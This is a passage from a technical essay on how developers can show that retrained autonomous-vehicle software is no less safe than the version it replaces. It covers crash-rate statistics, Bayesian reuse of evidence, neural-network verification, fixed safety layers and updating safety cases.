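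NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 273 million miles without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 431 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives 275 million miles without a death, based on the 2013 rate of 1.09.

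Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone. Fleets have since grown, and Waymo now reports more than four million driverless miles a week. At that rate, its cars could cover 273 million miles in about 16 months, which is still a very long time to leave one release unchanged.

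### Comparing two versions

An update has to be compared with the deployed version, whose true crash rate is also uncertain. If both versions drive *n* miles, with true rates *a* and *b*, the difference between their observed rates has a variance of (*a* + *b*)/*n*. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises the alarm when the difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors. To catch a real rise 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Solving for *n* gives the miles that each version must drive:

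n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (a + b) / (b − a)²

For a rise from 1 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, this is 6.18 × 2.2 / 0.04, or about 340 million miles for each version. By then the old version would have had about 340 crashes and the new one about 408. The number of crashes needed is the same for a 20% rise from any starting rate, so rarer events require more driving.

The table applies the formula to Waymo's crash rates up to June 2026, from the company's Safety Impact Data Hub. The times hold if the fleet drives four million miles a week and half the cars run each version.

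| Type of crash | Waymo's rate per million miles | To detect a 20% rise, each version needs | To detect a doubling, each version needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 507 million miles (5 years) | 28 million miles (14 weeks) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.2 billion miles (11 years) | 64 million miles (32 weeks) |
| Pedestrian injured | 0.026 | 13 billion miles (126 years) | 720 million miles (7 years) |
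| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 31 billion miles (about 300 years) | 1.7 billion miles (16 years) |

If a release stayed on the whole fleet for six weeks, it would cover about 24 million miles and have about 16 injury crashes. Comparing it with a predecessor that drove equally far would reliably detect a rise in the injury crash rate only if the rate more than doubled. For pedestrians, crash counts could not reveal even a doubling of risk before the release was replaced, so they could not show whether it met Koopman's rule that no group of road users should face a substantive increase in risk.

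Showing that a release is safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles, because the gap is so large. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. A release with a true rate of 0.67 would have a good chance of showing a statistically clear advantage in under two million miles, or about three days of driving by the whole fleet. However, a release with twice the injury crash rate of its predecessor would often pass the same test.

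Failing to detect a rise in crashes also doesn't show that there was none. Kalra and Paddock mention the usual remedy, a non-inferiority test, in which the developer chooses the largest acceptable increase and tries to rule it out. If both versions crash once per million miles, ruling out a 20% increase takes about 309 million miles of driving with each. A stricter limit takes more, and no amount of driving can rule out every increase. Small increases can also add up over several updates, and four in a row that each raise the crash rate by 20% would roughly double it.

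These calculations assume that both versions drive in the same conditions. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.56 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles, so moving cars from Phoenix to Los Angeles could make a new version look more than 50% worse. Running both versions at the same time in the same cities avoids most of this problem, but each version then drives only half the miles.

A fault that the deployed version does not have can appear after far fewer miles. After Waymo's August 2025 release, cars received about one school-bus citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, another 3.6 million miles during term time would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one more citation. Somebody still had to notice the violation and recognise it as new, and road driving could reveal the fault only after it had put children at risk.

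### What a long safety record shows about the newest release

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. It does not report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a useful comparison.

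Other methods give similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers. One covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. The other covered the first 56.7 million and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Insurance claims don't depend on which crashes people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment.

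The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, did its own analysis in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It read the reports of individual crashes and counted only those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. In about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

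This is strong evidence that the releases were, on average, safer than human drivers on the city streets where they drove, but much weaker evidence about any one release. Waymo says most of its analyses combine all driverless miles to date because dividing the miles would reduce statistical power.

A bad release can have little effect on the combined crash rate. Suppose the latest release had driven 24 million of the 271.3 million miles and had twice the usual rate of injury crashes. The combined rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.73 per million miles, and the advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82% to 81%.

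The August 2025 release is a real example. Waymo's analysis of its first 170 million miles, which ran to December 2025, found 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmarks, even though it included the weeks of the school-bus fault. Waymo linked no collisions to that fault. The benchmarks also exclude freeways, where Waymo's construction-zone failures occurred.

Teoh and colleagues give results by year, which comes closer to comparing versions. Waymo had 1.75 police-reportable crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024. But those rates come from 16 and 47 crashes, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five if the true rate had not changed. The mix of cities also changed, and each year covers an unknown number of releases.

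A long record can instead support the claim that the company's process for approving releases usually works. Waymo describes its record as a post-deployment check on that process. Teoh and colleagues conclude that the company is maintaining its level of safety as the technology and service area change. This is a good reason to expect the next release to be safer than a human driver, but it doesn't show whether that release will be worse than the last one.

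Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate these rates for other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which does not require mileage. This method could reveal a release that hits more cyclists in particular, but it would not detect a release that increased every type of crash by the same proportion.

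### Can the old version's miles count towards the new one?

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests used as evidence of reliability be run on the same version of the software as the one being assessed. By that standard, the count of test miles restarts at zero after every update. This seems wasteful for a small change, since the new version may share most of its behaviour with the old one.

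A group of statisticians and safety engineers has developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier mileage estimates ignored everything engineers knew before the road tests. Bayesian inference starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives, but nobody can justify a precise belief about every possible failure rate. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the least favourable set of detailed beliefs that fits them.

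For example, suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a car fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. In the least favourable case, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000. The car then completes 200 scenarios without a failure. That had a probability of 0.980 at the lower rate and 0.819 at the higher one, so the assessor's confidence becomes:

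0.8 × 0.980 / (0.8 × 0.980 + 0.2 × 0.819) = 0.827

Reaching 95% confidence takes about 1,730 scenarios without a failure. An assessor who started at 50% would need about 3,270.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) combines evidence from before and after a change. The method relies mainly on the assumption that the system is probably no worse after the change. The paper's example is a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and it leaves software updates to future work. It assumes 90% confidence that the car is no worse in summer, partly because difficult scenarios fall from 14% of driving to 9%. With the other numbers as above, the paper reports that 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that confidence after 200 summer scenarios rises from 0.844 to 0.899.

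Those figures appear to be too high. The same calculation can be applied to an old and a new software version, and the following beliefs satisfy every condition that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state:

| Degree of belief | Old version's failure rate | New version's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 |
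| 10% | Fails every time | 1 in 10,000 |

The new version is no worse than the old one in every row except the second, so the assessor is 90% confident that it is no worse. With 200 clean scenarios for the new version and none for the old, the confidence is 82.7%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios for the old version raises it to only 84.7%, and a method meant to give the worst-case confidence should not give a higher figure.

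With 10,000 clean scenarios for the old version, the confidence drops to 0.755. A clean record that long is most likely if the old version never fails, which in this example is the case where the new version is worse. The old record can reduce doubts that the two versions share, but not the doubt about whether the update made things worse.

If the assumption is false, the old record creates false confidence. Suppose the new version fails once in 500 scenarios. It would still have a 67% chance of completing 200 without a failure. If it did, an assessor who also relied on the old version's 1,000 clean scenarios would be about 85% confident in an untrue claim.

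The 90% therefore needs good evidence. Weather records can support it for a change of season, but no similar records exist for a retrained network. Scenario tests can provide some support, and so could the company's history if nearly all its earlier updates had been no worse than the versions they replaced. But to show that from crashes, the company would have needed hundreds of millions of miles for each of those updates, and the method was meant to avoid the need for so many miles.

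One of the researchers behind this work wrote to a mailing list for safety engineers (*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) that "strong claims remain hard to prove" even with these refinements. A more modest use of them is to decide how far to expand a release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer limits early driving and uses each failure-free period to justify the next, larger one. This suits a staged rollout because the developer only has to predict safety over the next stretch of driving.

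### Counting lesser events instead

Developers need fewer miles to compare versions if they count events that happen more often. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, responded to the RAND report by suggesting that developers count all crashes instead of deaths. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars, and that about a million miles without a crash would be enough to match the human crash rate. Hard braking and near-collisions are even more frequent. If a car brakes hard 100 times per million miles, developers can detect a 20% rise in hard braking after driving each version only 3.4 million miles.

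The substitute is useful only if it rises and falls with the harm that matters. Waymo's data show that even injury crashes, which are much closer to serious harm than hard braking is, can fail to do this. In the human benchmark, there are about 18 injury crashes for every one with a serious injury or death. At that ratio, about 10 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but the company counted about three. Some police reports were unavailable, which could have lowered the count, but the types of crash also differ. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark.

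The ratio can also change from year to year. Teoh and colleagues examined 736 incidents involving automated cars from several companies, most of them too minor for a typical driver to report. Between 2023 and 2024, the total rose from 224 to 362, while the number serious enough to report to the police fell from 67 to 61. This was partly because Cruise, a robotaxi company with a high share of serious incidents, stopped driverless operation in October 2023. A software update could also change the ratio, and the developer could then no longer use the old ratio to estimate serious incidents from minor ones.

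Hard braking is more difficult to interpret, because a change in either direction can be good or bad. A release will brake hard more often if it reacts to obstacles that aren't there, but it might also do so because it has learned to react to pedestrians its predecessor missed. Less hard braking can mean that a release is failing to detect pedestrians and so isn't braking for them. Near-collisions are probably a better guide, though their value depends on how the developer identifies them. Neither Waymo's data hub nor Teoh and colleagues' study reports hard braking or near-collisions by release, so neither can show whether a rise in either measure predicts a rise in crashes.

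Takeovers by test drivers, known as disengagements, have a longer public record. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, a period that included many software updates. A later paper on the same method, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), argues against using the trend in disengagements to support safety claims. Drivers may take over less often because the car has improved, or because they have come to trust it. Extending a falling trend to the next release also assumes that the release will continue the improvement, which is what the developer has to show.

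## Can a proof or a fixed safety layer cover an updated network?

Scenario tests and road driving cover only the situations that a car happens to meet. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a chosen set, including inputs that nobody has tried. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, define the task as proving that:

for every x in D_in, f(x) is in D_out

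Here f is the network, D_in is the set of inputs that the proof covers, and D_out is the set of outputs that engineers accept as safe. For a planner, D_in might be every combination of speed and distance with an object close ahead, and D_out every output that does not speed the car up. Such a proof applies to one set of weights. After retraining, engineers can write a new proof, show that the old one still holds, or keep the new weights within limits they have already checked. They can also leave the network unproved and let a simpler system overrule it.

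A proof of this kind covers one calculation at a time. A car that is already going too fast can hit a nearby object without ever speeding up towards it. Proving that the car won't collide with anything also requires assumptions about its brakes and other road users.

### Checking a changed weight

Suppose a tiny network receives two numbers between 0 and 1, the closeness of an object ahead (c) and the car's speed (s), and calculates:

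throttle = s

brake = 1.5c + 0.5s

acceleration = throttle − brake

The engineers want to prove that the car never accelerates when c is at least 0.8. They can prove this quickly with interval bounds, which are the lowest and highest possible values at each step. The throttle value lies between 0 and 1 and the brake value between 1.2 and 2, so the acceleration is at most 1 − 1.2 = −0.2.

The engineers save these limits, rounding the lowest brake value down to 1.1 to leave some room. The proof still works, because 1 − 1.1 is negative. Retraining then lowers the weight on closeness from 1.5 to 1.4. The brake value is now at least 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, which is above the saved limit, so the rest of the old proof still applies. Reusing it saves only one subtraction here, but could save most of the work of a new proof in a network with many layers.

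If the weight drops to 1.2, the brake value can be as low as 0.96, and the bound on acceleration becomes 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The proof then fails even though the network is safe, with a true maximum acceleration of −0.46. The bound is too high because it combines the highest throttle value, which occurs at full speed, with the lowest brake value, which occurs at a standstill. Engineers can fix the proof by splitting it into two cases. The bound is 0.5 − 0.96 = −0.46 for speeds up to 0.5 and 1 − 1.21 = −0.21 for higher speeds.

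### Reusing an old proof

Cheng and Yan save limits on the output values of every layer of a network. After retraining, they check whether each layer still turns all values within the previous layer's limits into values within its own. The checks are independent, so separate computers can run them at the same time. If a layer fails, engineers can calculate wider limits for it and the layers after it, until a later layer's values fall within its saved limits.

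They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a track by camera. Its network turned each image into one number, the horizontal position of the next point to steer towards. Rechecking four retrained versions took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original checking time. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel checks, so part of the saving comes from dividing up the work rather than from reusing the proof.

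The proof also covered only the layers after the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image. The verification tools could not handle the convolutional layers, so Cheng and Yan kept them fixed during retraining. For D_in they used the range of values that the convolutional layers had produced on the recorded images, plus a margin. If an update changed those layers, engineers would have to establish that range again.

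*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) reuses the case splits instead of the limits. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into two cases, one where a unit's input is positive and one where it is negative. It can keep splitting until it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the property. At worst, the number of cases doubles with each unit, so a network with 100 units could need 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

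Their tool, IVAN, records the splits used in the old proof. It starts the updated network's proof from those cases, leaving out splits that helped little. In their worked example, a network with four such units, verifying the updated version took nine bound calculations from scratch and three with IVAN. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a standard verifier on average for networks that classify small images, and 3.8 times as fast for networks used in aircraft collision avoidance. Speedups of this size would cut a ten-hour proof to about four hours or less, but they would not make it practical to verify a network a thousand times larger.

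### Keeping training inside a certified region

Engineers can also work out in advance which weights are safe. In the tiny network, if only the weight on closeness changes, interval bounds prove the property for any value of at least 1.25. Training can then use any data and any method, as long as the engineers reset the weight to 1.25 whenever it falls below that.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this for whole networks. They give each weight a range and widen the ranges as far as they can while keeping the network's worst-case accuracy on the old task above a minimum. They then train on the new task, and if a weight moves outside its range, they reset it to the nearest end. For a series of updates, they allow only weight values that fall within the safe ranges for every earlier task, so the ranges can shrink each time. If they have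 stored some old data, they can calculate new ranges around the current weights.

The certificate guarantees only a minimum average accuracy on the old task, so pass-to-fail cases are still possible. Suppose the deployed version recognises 980 of 1,000 pedestrians and the certificate guarantees at least 950. The update could miss 50 pedestrians, including at least 30 that the deployed version recognised.

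The average also comes from a sample. For a claim about all images of the same kind, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract an allowance from the accuracy:

allowance = √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

N is the number of test images and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 10,000 images and β = 5%, the allowance is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 150 million images. The images must also be a random sample, so engineers cannot fill the test set with hand-picked difficult scenes, although they could set a separate requirement for a category such as school buses.

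The experiments used small networks or small parts of large ones. In one, a network learned handwritten digits two at a time. Its two convolutional layers had about 1,800 weights between them, compared with two million in the smaller of *ContinualDrive*'s planners. For colour photographs, the team used ResNet18, a standard image network, but retrained only its final classifier after the first task. For text classifiers, they certified updates to a single layer trained on top of frozen large language models.

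Accuracy was often similar to that of methods without guarantees, such as EWC. Training on two pairs of digits took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. But the certified region can leave too little room to learn. In the hardest version of the digit test, accuracy on the second pair was 20%. Freezing the weights that mattered most for the old task raised it to 39%. Using a sample of the next task's data to choose a region with room for the weights that task needed instead raised it to 73%. A developer that already has the new driving logs could choose the region this way.

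### Could these proofs cover a driving network?

Network size is one obstacle, because interval bounds become looser with each layer. For the tiny network, the certified limit for the weight on closeness is 1.25, twice the true limit of 0.625. In an example by Cheng and Yan, the bound after two layers is 12.4, twice the true maximum of 6.2. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) presents a method that attaches a certificate to a network for each proved property and penalises training that goes beyond the certificate. The paper describes verification as possible for "small to medium size" networks.

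Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues reply that their method can, in principle, certify a network of any size. They concede that in a deep network the certified ranges for the early layers may be so narrow that those layers are effectively frozen. This could be a serious limitation in driving, because Kalb found that new weather disturbs those layers most. Engineers could freeze most of the network and prove properties only for a small retrained part, but the network could then learn only what that part can represent.

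Camera images are harder to cover with a proof than distances. Engineers can define "an object closer than ten metres" for a planner that receives distances, but nobody can define every image that contains a pedestrian. Each image in Cheng and Yan's experiment consists of 150,528 numbers, and a definition would have to state which combinations of them show a person. Verifiers therefore usually start with one recorded image and prove that small changes in its brightness do not change the network's answer. That proof does not cover a different pedestrian, or the same one seen from another angle.

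Cheng and Yan respond by monitoring the network while the car drives. If an image produces values outside the range that the proof covers, the monitor records it, and engineers extend the proof to the wider range. In their experiment, extending the proof took between 0.16% and 5.3% of the time needed for the original proof. But values inside the range can still be wrong. If the convolutional layers miss a pedestrian, they may produce the same values as for an empty road, and the monitor would not record the image.

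Proofs are therefore most practical for a small planner that receives a list of objects. Even there, they cover only the properties that engineers thought to write down.

### Using the new policy only where it seems better

Another approach requires no proof about the new network. The car keeps an older driving policy (the part that chooses its actions) and uses the new one only where there is good evidence that it is better. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested such a method in simulation. The method is closely related to the one by Cao and colleagues that *ContinualDrive* cites. An earlier version, in *Confidence-aware reinforcement learning for self-driving cars* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2021), let the learned policy intervene only when a rule-based policy seemed to be performing poorly and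 confidence in the learned policy was high.

Zhou and colleagues' older policy is a rule-based planner that chooses the best path on which it predicts no collision. They also train ten networks on different random selections of the driving data. Each network estimates how well the drive would end if the car took a given action once and then followed the rule-based planner. The learned action goes ahead only if:

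- enough of the ten networks rate it above the planner's action
- its average rating is at least as high
- both actions have appeared in training often enough.

If the estimates were exact, always choosing the better action would give an expected score at least as high as the rule-based planner's. In practice the estimates come from networks that can all be wrong in the same way, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

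The test was a left turn at a T-junction without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator, with 1,000 attempts at each stage of training. The combined system did better than the rule-based planner throughout training, and its success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8%. The learned policy alone did worse than the planner for roughly the first 120,000 training steps.

However, a successful turn earns 1 point, while a collision and a five-second stop both earn 0, so the score treats crashing and getting stuck as equally bad. Suppose the old planner completes 70 of 100 turns and gets stuck in the other 30, while the new policy completes 90 and crashes in 10. The new policy scores higher, even though the old planner never crashed. The method protects the score, so developers who want it to protect safety must penalise collisions much more than stops.

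It also matters which older policy an update is compared with, because an update can be better than a rule-based planner and still worse than the deployed version. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, make this objection to methods that use only a rule-based planner as the minimum standard. Their own method accepts a new policy only if a cautious estimate of its score is at least as high as the current policy's score.

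Importance sampling estimates the new policy's score from drives by the current one, giving more weight to drives that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. To get each drive's weight, the method divides the new policy's probability of choosing each recorded action by the current policy's, then multiplies these ratios together. If the new policy is 10% more likely to choose each of 50 recorded actions, that drive counts about 117 times as much as it would without weighting, so a few drives can dominate the estimate. The recordings also contain no evidence about actions that the current policy never takes. Because the score is an average, it can hide the loss of a safe behaviour.

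Experiments suggest that switching between an old and a new policy reduces the loss of performance but doesn't eliminate it. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), performance fell by 70% during continued training when the new policy drove alone. It fell by 50% when the new policy shared control with an older one, and by 20% when the choice between them also took confidence into account. Liu and colleagues' R2SE also switches between an old and a new planner, but its success rate at merging still fell.

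### What a fixed safety layer guarantees

A fixed safety layer is a part that engineers do not retrain and that can limit or override the learned planner. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, provides rules for such a layer. One rule sets the minimum distance to the vehicle in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

The car travels at speed v and the vehicle in front at speed u. During its response time ρ, the car may still accelerate at up to a. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b, while the vehicle in front brakes at no more than B. The first three terms give the distance the car needs to stop, and the last gives the shortest distance in which the vehicle in front can stop.

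If both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a half-second response, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared, the minimum distance is about 40 metres. If the gap falls below that, the safety layer makes the car brake. As long as the measurements and assumptions are correct, the car will not hit the vehicle in front, whatever the planner requests. This argument does not depend on the planner's weights, so it holds after any update to them. *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a checker by Zhang and colleagues that uses RSS in this way to give a learned driver safe fallback actions during training and evaluation.

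In a related design, often called Simplex, a simple controller takes over completely. It has to act while it can still bring the car to safety, so engineers need to know which states it can do that from. A simple controller is much easier to verify than a network. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down if radiation exceeds one threshold, and stops and waits for recovery if radiation exceeds a higher one. The controller has so few modes that software can check every possible sequence of events in a model of it.

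That robot can safely stop where it is, and it measures radiation directly. Stopping can be dangerous for a car on a freeway, and no sensor directly measures whether an object is a pedestrian. A car's safety layer usually needs perception software to find nearby objects, and that software may contain networks that engineers retrain.

Suppose the true gap is 35 metres and the deployed perception software is accurate to within 5%. It reports less than 37 metres, and the safety layer brakes. If a retrained version reports 42 metres, the same layer does not brake. Engineers can add a margin for measurement errors, but they then have to show that every new version's errors stay within that margin. They could also give the layer its own sensors and software, such as a radar system that is never retrained. This would protect the distance rule, but radar cannot tell whether a school bus has its stop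 arm out.

Leaving a rule unchanged does not guarantee that it will keep working either. In Waymo's August 2025 release, new predictions made the old rule against blocking buses work incorrectly. The RSS distance rule might not have intervened, since a car can pass a stopped bus without being too close to anything. A safety layer would have needed a separate rule about school buses and perception software that recognised them.

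A fixed layer also sets a minimum and does not compare two releases. If the deployed version normally keeps 60 metres from the vehicle in front and the update keeps 45, both satisfy the 40-metre rule, but the update leaves less margin for error.

### The cost of caution

A safety layer based on worst-case assumptions can make a car drive too cautiously. In the RSS example, the minimum distance is 40 metres because the formula assumes the vehicle in front can brake twice as hard as the car. If both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, 13 metres is enough. A larger gap encourages other drivers to cut in, and the car then has to brake to restore the distance. Zhou and colleagues point out that a fixed set of permitted actions can also exclude the best one. For example, a rule against crossing a lane marking could prevent a car from steering around a child.

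Designers can limit the layer to emergencies and leave ordinary driving to the planner if they can specify the emergencies in advance. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, doubt that a fixed set of rules can cover the variety of real roads. Their system, SAGE, predicts danger a few steps ahead and hands control to a person or a fallback controller when the predicted danger exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher in familiar situations than in unfamiliar ones, so the car can drive less cautiously where its predictions have been accurate. A learned model makes these predictions, so engineers who retrain it have to check again that the handover happens in time.

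## Can the old safety case be reused for the new version?

Proofs and fixed safety layers cover only part of driving, so developers combine them with tests, road data and engineering judgement in a safety case. After retraining, some of that evidence is about a network the car no longer uses. Developers could write a new case for every release, but those who update often would prefer to keep the parts that still hold.

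### A safety case for pedestrian detection

A safety case starts with a broad claim about safety. As Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, engineers split this claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence, such as a test result. They also write down the assumptions behind the claims.

Koopman (2021) gives a short example with the top claim "System avoids pedestrians". The sub-claims are that the car detects pedestrians, steers around them, and stops if it can't. A real case also needs numbers. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) derives some for a stop-sign detector, using assumptions about the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of camera frames once the sign is within 80 metres, and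 place it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A pedestrian detector could have a similar case. Suppose a car drives only on lit city streets, at up to 50 km/h. It needs about 33 metres to stop from that speed: 14 metres in the second it takes to detect someone and react, and 19 metres of braking at 5 metres per second squared. So the engineers require the car to detect pedestrians by the time they are 40 metres away. The software confirms a pedestrian when the detector finds them in at least three of five consecutive frames. If the detector finds people in 95% of frames and its misses are independent, the software will fail to confirm about 0.12% of pedestrians.

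The engineers then retrain the detector on new data without changing its design.

| Part of the safety case | Basis for the deployed version | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives only on lit streets at up to 50 km/h | Its ODD | Survives |
| The car can stop within 33 metres | Brake tests and a one-second allowance for reacting | Survives, after a check that the new detector runs as fast as the old one |
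| The training data are correctly labelled and cover the ODD | Review of the data | Survives for the old data; engineers must review the new data |
| The detector finds pedestrians in 95% of frames within 40 metres | Labelled test images | Rerun on images kept out of training |
| It places them within 1 metre of their true position | The same images, with measured distances | Rerun |
| The planner stops for confirmed pedestrians or steers around them | Closed-loop simulation | Rerun, because the new detector makes different errors |
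| Misses in successive frames are independent | An assumption based on the old detector's misses | Unknown without new tests on video |
| The list of dangerous errors is complete | Study of the old detector's failures | Unknown without a search for new kinds of failure |
| The car rarely hits pedestrians | Miles driven with the old detector | Unknown, because the old miles count only if the new detector is no worse |

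A new detector can score better on the image test and still be more dangerous if its misses are not independent, as the old safety case assumed. Suppose it finds pedestrians in 97% of frames, which the image test alone would show as an improvement, but all its misses involve the same 3% of people, perhaps those using wheelchairs. The software would then fail to confirm 3% of pedestrians instead of 0.12%.

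This safety case also has no claim about the deployed version, so a fall from 99% of frames to 96% would still meet the 95% requirement. Engineers who want to rule out such a regression have to add a claim that the new detector is no worse than the old one.

### Tracing the effects of a change

Change impact analysis means working out which claims and pieces of evidence a change may have invalidated. In ordinary code, engineers can often do this by tracing dependencies. If a programmer changes the function that calculates stopping distance, software tools can list every function that uses it, and engineers can look up the requirements and tests for each one. If the code that reads traffic lights never uses the stopping distance, its old test results normally still apply, though they may not if, for example, the change slows down the whole computer.

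In a neural network, the same search would return almost everything. Even in the two-weight braking model, tracing shows only that a change made for the bag could affect braking for the pedestrian, and engineers have to run the model to learn how much. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that even a small change in the training data can have unpredictable effects.

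*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends more testing to compensate, including regression tests after each change. For systems that change too often to test this way, it suggests defining acceptable ranges for their parameters. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues later calculated such ranges for the weights of small networks.

Tracing dependencies between components is still useful. Before Waymo's August 2025 release, a list of everything that used the changed predictions should have included the older rule against blocking buses. Engineers could then have retested that rule, although the list would not have shown that it would misfire at school buses.

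Engineers can also trace a change in driving conditions to the data it affects. *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Carlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents a partly automated tool for this and demonstrates it on a pedestrian detector. If a company extended its service to unlit roads, such a tool could flag that all the test images came from lit streets. It would help less if the company retrained the detector for the same streets, because the conditions would not have changed.

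### Proposals for keeping part of the case

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid rebuilding the safety case from scratch, but they have illustrated these methods with examples instead of trying them on real updates to driving systems.

**Transfer Assurance** comes from the University of York, where Paterson and colleagues also developed AMLAS, a method for building the safety case of a learned component. AMLAS has six stages, covering the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. According to Picardi and colleagues, current practice would require developers to repeat the whole process after any retraining. They want the effort to be proportional to the change.

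Under this proposal, developers first identify conditions that would undermine the safety case and build monitors for them. For example, if a speech recogniser learned only from adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. When a monitor raises an alert, or the developers want to change the model, people work out which parts of the case are affected. They may restrict where the system operates instead of retraining it. If they retrain it, they choose a method that limits the new assurance work, such as freezing some of the network's layers, and repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS.

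For the pedestrian detector, this could save repeating the work on its role and requirements and the review of the old data. It would save much less of the testing, because the retrained layers can change the output for any image even if most layers are frozen. Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partly re-assuring a model that learns in steps. Their paper describes a concept and does not report a trial.

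Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, turn each piece of evidence into a measurement or a formula and label it with tags such as "braking distance". After a change, engineers search for the relevant tags, and the software marks evidence that no longer holds. If every item still holds, they only update the stored values. If some items fail, collecting more data may fix them. A more fundamental change can require rewriting the safety argument.

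This works well when a formula gives the effect of the change. If the company raised the pedestrian example's speed limit to 60 km/h, the software could calculate a new stopping distance of about 44 metres and flag the 40-metre requirement. No formula gives the retrained detector's miss rate, so the software could only list the tests for engineers to rerun. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype and illustrated it with the emergency braking of a guided vehicle in a factory. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a similar approach for their nuclear-store robot, in which software repeats the checks that take little effort after a change and people review the highest-stakes claims.

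**Assurance 2.0**, developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires engineers to include counterarguments, called defeaters, in the safety case and either refute each one or explicitly accept the remaining risk. In the pedestrian example, one defeater would be that the detector keeps missing the same people. If the case lists it, engineers have a reason to check it again after retraining.

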